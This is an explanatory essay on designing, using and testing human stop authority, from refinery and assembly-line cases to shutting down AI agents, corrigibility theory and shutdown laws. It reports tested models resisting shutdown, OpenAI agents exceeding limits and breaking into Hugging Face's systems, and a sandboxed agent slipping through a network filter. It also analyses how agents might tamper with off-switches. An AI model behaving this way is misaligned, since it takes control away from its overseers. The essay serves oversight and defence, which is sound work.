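Two hours would have been enough for an emergency shutdown, or at least for emptying the pipe. Some of those present recommended a shutdown, but none of them formally used the authority to stop the work, and they left the decision to the managers. One employee told investigators, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions." Another suggested stopping to think again, but gave up when a manager answered that this was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. The employee did not want to "take any flack for stopping the job myself."

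Workers at the refinery did use their authority in simpler cases, such as when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. Those stops took a few minutes, but stopping a crude unit halts the first stage of refining, and here it also meant overruling a group that seemed to agree.

Chevron had reason to expect this. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics at the refinery, 95% wanted to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said that they would. Other answers got worse over the next two years:

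| | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and mechanics who thought stopping work could get you in trouble | 7% | 12% |
| Operators and mechanics who expected people who stopped work to get support | 42% | 39% |
| Managers and engineers who would stop anyone's unsafe work at any time | 77% | 64% |

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board treats the first and last changes as statistically significant. The first probably is, but the last is less certain. Only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, and a change as large as theirs would turn up by chance about one time in nine. The middle row matters more than either change, because in both years most of the people doing the hands-on work did not count on support if they stopped a job.

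The Board also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas, who stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would get angry, and they doubted that speaking up would work.

The Board concluded that a company shouldn't rely on one person's assertiveness during an emergency. Chevron has since written a leak protocol that lists situations in which the crew must shut the unit down, and this leak would have been one of them. Someone still has to compare the leak with the list, but she no longer has to persuade 39 other people that her judgement is better than theirs.

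### Who may recommend a stop and who may order one

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked California to let refinery workers stop any work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. California adopted a narrower rule. As Perez describes it, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

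This split makes sense because a refinery holds hot material under pressure, and shutting it down in the wrong order can itself cause a fire or a toxic release. A mechanic who sees a pipe leaking may not know how to shut the unit down safely.

People at Richmond recommended a shutdown, and it made no difference. The power to order one might have mattered more, because the operator in charge could have used it without the managers' agreement, if he was willing to. A recommendation would carry more weight if the person in charge had to answer it at once and record their reasons, because doing nothing would then be recorded as their decision.

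### Toyota's line-stop cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord that runs above the line. The first pull lights a sign and plays a tune to call a team leader, but the line keeps moving. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise the line stops automatically.

Pulling this cord takes much less courage than stopping a crude unit. The worker is asking for help, which people on the line do all the time. She doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the line will stop unless someone decides it shouldn't, whereas the unit at Richmond kept running unless someone decided to stop it.

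In 1984, Toyota and General Motors reopened a troubled GM factory in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers. Under GM, these workers were not supposed to stop the line. Toyota gave them a cord to stop it and introduced the rest of its methods, and the factory's quality soon came close to that of Toyota's plants in Japan. So much changed at once that nobody can say how much the cord contributed, but the same people evidently worked very differently under the new rules.

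A car assembly line is unusually easy to stop and restart, so a refinery couldn't copy its stop cord directly. A company with AI agents could come closer by letting anyone on the team flag an agent's work. The agent would then pause after five minutes unless the engineer responsible had looked at the problem and cancelled the flag.

### Why stopping looks like a mistake

When someone stops a job, everyone can see the lost hours and who caused them. Unless somebody investigates, a stop that prevented an accident looks just like a needless one. An operator who thinks about her own position may therefore wait for much stronger evidence before stopping a job than her company would want.

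In the earlier example of a cleanup script, the company's costs gave a stopping threshold of about 1%. Suppose the supervisor thinks only about blame. She expects an amount b for a needless stop and d for a missed danger. If someone investigates every stop and clears her when the danger was real, then:

- she stops when p > b / (b + d)

If nobody investigates, she gets the blame for stopping even when she was right:

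- she stops when p > b / d

Let the blame for a needless stop, b, be 10 and the blame for missing a danger, d, be 90. If 40 people are standing around a leak and none of them stops the job, each takes a fortieth of d, or 2.25, but a person who stops the job needlessly takes all 10.

| Who shares the blame for a missed danger | Threshold if someone investigates stops | Threshold if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
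| She alone | 10% | 11% |
| She and 39 others | 82% | She never stops |

In the last case, she loses 10 by stopping but only 2.25 by not stopping, even if an accident is certain. These figures are invented, and real people also care whether anyone gets hurt, so they should be more willing to stop than the model suggests. Still, the model helps explain why a crowd can be slower to act than one person.

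To make her threshold match its own, the company has to make the ratio of b to d equal the ratio of its own costs, which is 1 to 100 in the cleanup example. With 40 people sharing the blame, b would have to fall from 10 to about 0.02. Raising d instead is risky, because people who fear heavy blame tend to hide their near misses, and the blame may fall on someone who could not have prevented the harm.

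### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this last problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over what the system did absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 1999, a fire killed four people at the Tosco Avon refinery in California. The refinery's managers said that the workers had the authority to stop the unsafe job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out that a worker who uses this authority may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions while idle contractors cost the company money.

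Responsibility is harder to assign when the person could have acted. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She bore some of the blame because she could have braked. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove, and had left one person to monitor a car in which she rarely had to intervene.

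A ship's captain also answers for other people's mistakes, but she trains her officers, writes their orders and can take control of the ship. Blaming a stop-holder is fair only if she could see the danger in time and had a working way to stop it. A company can check this before an accident by walking through a plausible failure with her and finding out what she would know at each point.

### Whether human oversight is worth requiring

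Ben Green is more sceptical about human oversight in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some forbid decisions made by the algorithm alone. Others require that an official be free to overrule it, or that the official's involvement be meaningful.

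Green compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms, including automation bias, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and gives the agency someone to blame. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

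One reply is that oversight fails when the job is badly designed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if she has the power to change the outcome, the information to judge it, enough self-control and the right intentions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that a person may be there for purposes besides catching errors, such as slowing a decision down or treating the people it affects with dignity. Lawmakers should therefore specify what they want the person to do. Neither paper conflicts much with Green's demand for evidence.

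Much of this evidence comes from people who review recommendations one by one. It may not apply as well to someone who can halt a whole system, because she acts rarely and can wait for a pattern to emerge. But pilots also have a rarely needed stop with well-defined criteria, and they mostly don't use it even when those criteria are met. Anyone who relies on a human stop should therefore have evidence that people use it.

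### What stopped harmful AI systems

In Perez's study of AI incidents, about 80% of the systems kept running, which gives some idea of how often people use a stop they hold. He started with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently coded the other 1,400, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

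Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

People and institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private bodies stopped 76 systems, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

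Nobody used a stop in 972 incidents, although one was available in 340 of them. In the other 632, someone would first have had to build a stop or create the authority to use one. When a stop was available, people used it in about 41% of incidents. The true rate is probably higher, since the database misses many successful stops.

By type of harm, the 632 cases divide as follows:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
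|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

In the last row, 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems rather than vehicles or robots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Among autonomous systems of every kind, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, but only six of those 30 involved software agents. The study therefore offers little guidance to someone supervising a coding or office agent.

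The coding is also less reliable on whether a stop was feasible. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on this in only about 60% of incidents, compared with about 80% for what had stopped the system. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was only 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the people who reviewed agent actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The figure of 340 is rough because it depends on this judgement to separate unused stops from missing ones. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models from rival companies can evidently make the same mistake. These cases were chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious.

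The table also reflects Perez's rule of coding deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority, although no reliable technology exists to screen them in advance. If all 236 informational cases moved to the other column, the share of gaps due to missing authority would fall from 80% to 43%. Moving them all would go too far, but the drop shows how much that share depends on the rule. The finding that most systems kept running is firmer, because resolving the doubtful cases the other way would raise the share that kept running from 80% to about 86%.

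Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle, but he counts a stop as possible even if it would have needed technology nobody had built yet. One such case is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

### Choosing who holds the stop

The more harm a needless stop does, the fewer people should be able to order it. If a pause loses only a few minutes' work, a company can let everyone who works near an AI agent pause it, but it should be more careful about who can order a full shutdown that leaves payments half made. The people nearest the danger need some way to act, even if they have no account on the system. Perez gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no permissions and no switch to press.

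When everyone has the authority to stop a system, it can feel like no one's job to use it, as the escalator and refinery examples suggest. One named person should therefore be on duty, even if others may also stop the agent. It helps if that person has something to protect. In July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. Its staff were defending their own systems and had no reason to let someone else's test finish.

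The person on duty shouldn't have to meet a production target that stopping the agents would make harder to reach. A manager whose bonus depends on how many tasks the agents complete will find reasons to let them run. Moving the authority to a separate safety team removes this conflict, but that team will know less about the work and may make more needless stops. A compromise is to keep the person on duty in the production team and exclude the hours lost to good-faith stops from that team's targets.

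### Protecting people who stop in good faith

American law protects some employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers in that case had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor because a colleague had recently fallen through it to his death.

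This protection is narrow. A worker who refuses a task keeps herself safe, but the plant may keep running without her. Someone who pauses an AI agent to protect customers' data isn't in physical danger, so her employer has to write its own rule to cover her.

Such a rule should judge a stop by what the supervisor knew at the time. If the threshold for stopping is a 1% chance of harm, a supervisor who stops actions just over it will turn out to be wrong about 99 times in 100, but each stop is still a good decision. A company that counts needless stops against its staff will punish them for following its own policy. It can still ask supervisors to explain their stops, and discipline anyone who stops an agent out of spite.

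The company should also ask supervisors why they let actions continue. Airlines can count unstable approaches that end safely because aircraft record their speed and height. A company could similarly list every action that ran despite meeting the stopping criteria, and have someone discuss a few with the supervisor each week. This would reveal missed stops even when nothing went wrong, and supervisors would have to explain letting actions run as well as stopping them.

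### When a supervisor steps in too readily

A supervisor who knows that nobody will blame her may start to intervene too often. An officer whose captain keeps taking the conn will learn to wait for orders, as naval commanders do when a superior directs them too closely. He also never finds out whether his own decision would have worked. Perez cites research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that an AI system that learns from rewards can also learn the wrong lesson, and may come to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

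The operator's lost initiative is part of the cost of a needless stop. Suppose the stop wastes $500 of work and makes the operator hesitate over later decisions, costing another $500. If the mistake it was meant to prevent would cost $50,000, counting the hesitation raises the probability of a mistake above which stopping is worthwhile from about 1% to 2%. If the mistake would cost $1,000, that threshold rises from about 33% to 50%. Protecting the operator's initiative is therefore a good reason to let small mistakes happen, but not to hold back when the harm could be serious.

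If there is time, she can first ask the operator a question, such as what will happen to the customer records if this step fails, and leave the decision with the operator. If she has to take over, she should explain why when she hands control back, so that the operator has a better chance of taking the same action without her next time.

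## Building a stop that works, and restarting afterwards

A supervisor can press stop at the right moment and still fail, because the machine may keep running or stop in a dangerous state. What she has to do depends on the machine. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a process plant, a railway and an AI agent as examples.

### Four kinds of stop

An escalator needs only a simple stop, which anyone can trigger by pressing a button. Its safe state, the condition in which a halted system does no further harm, is motionless steps. Because an abrupt stop can make riders fall, Washington's transit authority in the 1980s made ordinary halts with a "glide stop" that slowed the steps over as much as five feet, while the emergency stop took effect at once.

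The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, makes a similar distinction. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. Keeping the power on until the machine has stopped can be safer, because a powered motor can brake a heavy saw blade in seconds, while the blade may spin for a minute if the power is cut.

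Trained staff shut down a process plant in a set order, because its equipment holds heat, pressure and half-finished reactions that closing a valve at the wrong moment can release. An automatic system backs them up by moving the valves when a reading becomes dangerous. Engineers commonly design this system so that a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards its safe state. Somebody has to define that state beforehand, as a particular arrangement of valves, temperatures and pressures, and protect the system that produces it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware for reprogramming the safety controllers, but only because it had shut the plant down by accident.

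A train that halts on the line becomes an obstacle for the train behind, so stopping it safely also requires warning other trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train walked back at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and then go on cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. This is the reverse of command by negation, in which the operator may proceed if he hears nothing.

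Whether a stopped train is safe also depends on where it is. When a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get out. Passengers may not know this. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 climbed out onto the track. People who use a stop control need to know that their signal has been received.

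A train that has stopped safely may not stay stopped. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators in Canada and the United States responded with rules about securing unattended trains. A safe state has to last when nobody is watching, and someone who arrives later to deal with another problem shouldn't be able to undo it by accident.

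An AI agent needs a distributed stop, because its parts run in several places and often belong to different companies. Perez lists six points at which someone could halt it:

| Where to halt the agent | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's program may retry or find another route | Company using the agent |
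| The server running the agent's program | The program, if it starts again elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests already under way | Model provider |
| The processors in those servers | The program, if it runs on other machines | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Anything already under way in outside systems | Utility or data centre |

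Cutting the power is the closest equivalent to a category 0 stop. It doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent, and it may destroy the logs that would show what the agent did. Pausing the agent while its passwords still work is more like a category 2 stop, because the agent can act again as soon as it resumes. For most agents, the supervisor will want something like a category 1 stop, a controlled halt that ends with the agent unable to act.

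### Shutting down an agent that has sent a payment

Suppose a small firm's agent has told the bank to pay a supplier $4,800 and has started three helper agents: one updates the accounts, one emails suppliers, and one prepares tomorrow's payments. The owner then learns that the supplier's new bank details are fake. As Gulf News points out about a similar case, stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction that another system has already received. She could carry out the stop as follows.

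1. Authenticate the order. The program that runs the agent checks that the order comes from the owner's account, because an agent that goes by a display name will obey an impostor. This check has to be quick. The firm can accept a pause from any member of staff and demand stronger proof for anything harder to reverse. A stop order should never include deleting files or handing over access.
2. Block new actions. The program refuses to carry out any more of the model's requests, whatever the model produces. If a database change is half done, the program first completes it or rolls it back, because cutting it off midway could corrupt the accounts.
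3. Revoke credentials. The owner cancels the passwords and digital keys that give the agent access to the bank, the email system and the accounts. Otherwise a second copy of the program could carry on. Some keys work until they expire, so short-lived ones are safer. She also needs her own login to the bank, because she can't cancel a payment with access she has just revoked.
4. Halt the helpers. If each of the three helpers has started three more, halting the original agent leaves 12 running. The program that starts the helpers should keep the list of them, since the agent's own list may be incomplete.
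5. Cancel pending work. The owner asks the bank to stop the payment if it hasn't gone through. She clears any emails waiting to go out and removes scheduled jobs, including any that would start the agent again.
6. Check effects outside the system. The bank's records show whether the payment is pending, complete or recoverable. A quiet dashboard doesn't, because connected services may still be working through earlier instructions. She also finds out which suppliers received emails and which account entries are wrong.
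7. Preserve records. She keeps the logs, the agent's instructions, the versions of the model and program, and a note of everything she cancelled.

The fourth step is easy to overlook when the agent seems to cooperate. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines the shutdown problem in a way that separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and it counts the system as shut down only if any agents it created have shut down too. An agent could fully accept the owner's order and still leave 12 helpers running.

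The order of the steps can change. If the bank releases payments at 5 p.m. and the owner learns of the fraud at 4:55, she should phone the bank first. Record-keeping is last on the list but has to begin long before the emergency, with the program continuously copying its logs to a place the agent can't alter. None of the laws Perez examined specifies a sequence or defines a safe state for an agent. A reasonable definition for this firm is that nothing the agent started can still act, someone has traced every instruction it sent, and restarting the server would not start the agent again.

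A stop can also begin before anyone is sure that something is wrong. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that for its most severe monitoring alerts, relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As with Toyota's cord, the default is to stop. But an agent that takes four actions a second could take 7,200 in those 30 minutes. For a payment agent, it would be better to block payments as soon as the alert sounds and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to pause its other activity.

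### Whether the agent accepts being stopped

None of these steps relies on the agent's consent, but they are much easier when the agent accepts the stop. Such an agent reports the helpers it has started and doesn't look for a way around a block. Some tested models have resisted shutdown, and OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits in a July 2026 incident. Perez cautions that the tests use artificial situations and show that resistance is possible, not how common it is.

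In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues called the desired attitude corrigibility. Thorstad (2026) lists their four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves their ability to correct it as the system changes.

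It is hard to write down goals that produce this behaviour. Suppose an agent values carrying on with its work at 10, and thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. It could tamper with the button and cut that chance to 10%, or press the button itself, which raises the chance to 90% because the button sometimes sticks. What it prefers depends on the value that its designer gives to being shut down:

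| Value of being shut down | Tamper with the button | Leave it alone | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |

In the first row the agent tampers, and in the last it shuts itself down when it should be working. Soares and colleagues looked for ways to balance the two values, as in the middle row, but found none that met all their conditions. An agent that is exactly indifferent has no reason to tamper, but also none to put any effort into repairing a broken button. Their analysis concerns idealised agents that calculate the value of every outcome, and current language models may not behave that way.

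Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) states the problem as a set of theorems. The first covers any agent that meets six conditions. Most are ordinary requirements of consistency, such as that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then.

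The other theorems show that such agents will often interfere even when they have to give something up to do it, and that useful qualities such as patience can make this worse. A patient agent gives more weight to the work it could do next month, so it has more to lose from being shut down today.

Thorstad's main objection is to the sixth condition. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but lose that preference when someone orders it to stop. The order is evidence that something may be wrong, and the agent may also care about respecting what people want. In the payment example, an agent that trusted the owner would infer from her order that the payment was probably a mistake, and would no longer want to finish it.

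This is a fair criticism of any claim that capable agents must resist, but it shouldn't reassure a supervisor much. Thorstad is mainly arguing about existential catastrophes, in which the danger is extreme and people could make that clear to the agent. An office manager who stops an agent without explaining why gives it much less evidence that anything is wrong, and she can't easily check whether it cares about her wishes. Thornley's theorems don't show that an agent will always try to interfere with the button, or that it will succeed if it tries. It will leave the button alone if it would lose more by tampering than it stands to gain, which is one reason to put the controls where the agent can't easily reach them.

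Thornley has also proposed training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Their agents learned to choose short and long runs about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects that this wastes much useful work. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, while the neutral agent averages 50.5. This loss arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs, so it would matter less in a job where the supervisor sets the length of the run.

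Another proposal is to rank obedience above everything. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an ordinary scale of values can't express a rule that an agent must never evade a shutdown order. If evasion loses the agent 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 justifies it. Under their scheme, no amount of task value can outweigh the order. The agent would then obey at any moment, including halfway through a database change. The authors accept that the surrounding systems must be able to handle this. The agent would also obey a mistaken or forged order, which makes the authentication step more important.

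Agents that keep learning on the job pose a different problem because they can learn from the stops themselves. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching boxes from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, its supervisor cuts outdoor trips short and sends the robot back in, so half of those trips earn nothing. A robot that averages its actual earnings values an outdoor trip at 5 and begins to stay indoors. The supervisor meant to keep the robot dry but has also taught it to avoid the more valuable job.

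Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning values the first step outside by the best thing the robot could do next, instead of by what it did after the supervisor intervened, so the trip keeps its value of 10. Other methods need changes to achieve the same. This removes one way an agent can learn to avoid interruption, but an agent that already understands its off switch could still plan around it. A robot that learns nothing from interruptions also won't learn from the ones meant as corrections.

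The Off-Switch Game argued that an agent might also accept a stop because it is uncertain what the supervisor wants, but that too depended on assumptions she can't check from outside. Perez concludes that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, so it must rest on controls the agent can't alter or bypass. Training is still worth doing, because those controls cover only the ways around the stop that somebody thought of, and an agent that isn't looking for others is less likely to find one.

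### What current rules require

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Only three of those, including the EU AI Act, apply to a system that is already running. Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can intervene or press a "stop" button that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, a company using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

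The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority can order someone to press the stop button. Authorities can restrict a system's sale or recall it, which is slower. Many coding and office agents will also fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 won't apply to them.

The Act originally applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A buyer relying on the article should first check which date now applies to her system.

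Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published advice that comes closer to what an agent's supervisor needs. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported it on August 20. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC says organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, which limits what they can communicate with, and should be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Organisations should also make it easy for others to tell whose agent is contacting them. This would have helped Hugging Face when it was stopping OpenAI's agents in July.

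According to Gulf News, the NCSC advises that halting the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the connection between agents and the infrastructure running their models. This advice covers at least two of Perez's six points. In other guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop the agent.

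This is only advice, however, and the August version is interim until the NCSC publishes formal guidance. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the government has since promised to look at stronger legal protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

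California is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts to develop recommendations, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. The checks are a useful addition because Article 14 requires a stop but doesn't require an outsider to test it. The order doesn't show that a reliable shutoff for these models exists.

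| | Force | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, once it applies | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a stop | What a safe state is, and who may order a stop |
| NCSC advice, August 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations should be able to halt agents at once, with network and model links among the things they may need to cut | Whether anyone has to comply |
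| California order, September 2026 | Starts a process | Experts recommend shutoffs and independent checks | What developers will have to build |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that the US Congress hasn't passed, is more detailed than any of these. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its activity data. The bill doesn't specify the order in which to apply the measures.

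### The suspension and return of Fable 5

A stop also needs published conditions for ending it, which the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lacked. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days. It was the same model as Mythos 5 but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government's order cited a way around these classifiers.

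Access to the models returned in stages. By June 26, the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and on July 1 it made Fable 5 available worldwide again. The suspension lasted 19 days.

It was sensible to restart with evidence of a repair and a limited group first. But the government never published its order, so a hospital or a software company that relied on Fable 5 couldn't tell whether the model would be gone for a day or a year, or what would bring it back. It is also unclear how much the repair proved, because blocking one bypass doesn't show that no others exist. The two sides would have had less to argue about in June if they had agreed on a test beforehand, such as requiring that independent specialists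 fail to get past the safeguards in a set number of hours.

Aviation regulators do this better. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the order in November 2020. It eventually specified the corrective work that every aircraft needed "before further flight", as part of a package that included new software and pilot training, but it set no date for the aircraft's return. The aircraft could return before the crash investigations finished, because the decision depended on proof that the known fault was gone.

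A stop of fixed length is simpler but has little to do with the risk. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, criticising it for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An operator who could have shown within a month that a rig was safe had no way to restart early, and the operator of a dangerous rig could have waited for the order to expire.

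### Setting conditions for a restart

The reasoning behind the stopping threshold also works in reverse. Staying off costs money each day, while restarting risks a repeat of the harm:

- restart when daily chance of harm × loss < daily cost of staying off

If the small firm spends $200 a day paying suppliers by hand, and another fraudulent payment would cost it $20,000, it should restart the agent once the chance of such a payment is below 1% a day. Days without fraud during the shutdown aren't evidence that the agent is safe to restart, because it can't pay anyone while it is switched off. The chance falls only when someone changes something and tests it.

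The owner should write the conditions before she needs them, when she isn't under pressure to catch up on unpaid bills. For the payment agent, they might be:

- The agent holds back the payment when someone replays the forged message, and also when the forgery is worded differently.
- Someone has checked every payment from the affected period against the bank's records.
- The agent's saved notes no longer contain the fake bank details.
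- The agent has new credentials, and these don't let it change a supplier's bank details.
- A named person who doesn't answer for the backlog has approved the restart.

The second condition prevents duplicate payments. If the owner halted the agent after the bank received a payment instruction but before the agent recorded it, the agent's notes will show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again soon after restarting.

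Fewer people should be able to restart the agent than to pause it, because a careless restart could repeat the loss. Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who approves a restart, since technical staff know how to disconnect a system while business and risk teams know what an interruption affects. In a small firm, the owner and her accountant could approve restarts.

The agent can then return in stages, as Fable 5 did. In the first week it might prepare payments without sending them, and in the second it might send only those the owner has approved. Each stage needs its own condition for stopping again, or the firm will tend to treat the restart as final. Until the agent is fully back in service, somebody has to pay the remaining suppliers by hand, so the firm needs at least one person who still knows how.

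## Testing the arrangement and changing the operator's discretion

OpenAI expected its training runs to stop automatically in an emergency, but on September 20, 2026, one did not. An agent in a training sandbox had found a gap in the network filter and begun sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's account, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, mentions "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Perhaps some staff assumed nothing was wrong because the run was still going. A drill could have exposed both the fault in the automatic stop and the confusion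 among staff before a real emergency.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a supervisor needs to know:

- share of dangers missed = dangerous test actions that went ahead / all dangerous test actions
- share of needless stops = harmless test actions that somebody stopped / all harmless test actions
- time to verified halt = time from the stop order until someone confirms, from records the agent can't alter, that nothing it started can still act
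- share of required calls made = required calls the operator made / situations in which it had to call

The supervisor should look at the first two together, since lowering one tends to raise the other. She should also count the agent's unnecessary calls, because an agent can make every required call simply by calling about everything.

The third measure counts from the stop order, so it leaves out the time people take to notice a problem and decide to give the order. After the September incident, OpenAI built Control Room, a central service that must authorise each research job before a model can produce output for it. According to NDTV, a job can make no further progress 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop it. If staff took 15 minutes to acknowledge the problem, as they did in September, those 35 seconds would be less than 4% of the total. Testers should separately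 record the time from the start of the problem to the order.

### Planted actions, dangerous and harmless

In the first test, a tester plants dangerous actions in ordinary work, much as Anthropic did in its approval experiment, and records whether anyone stops them. She also plants situations in which the agent has to call, such as a change in a supplier's bank details. Because she knows how many she planted, she can calculate what share of the required calls the agent made, and she doesn't have to search its records for questions it should have asked.

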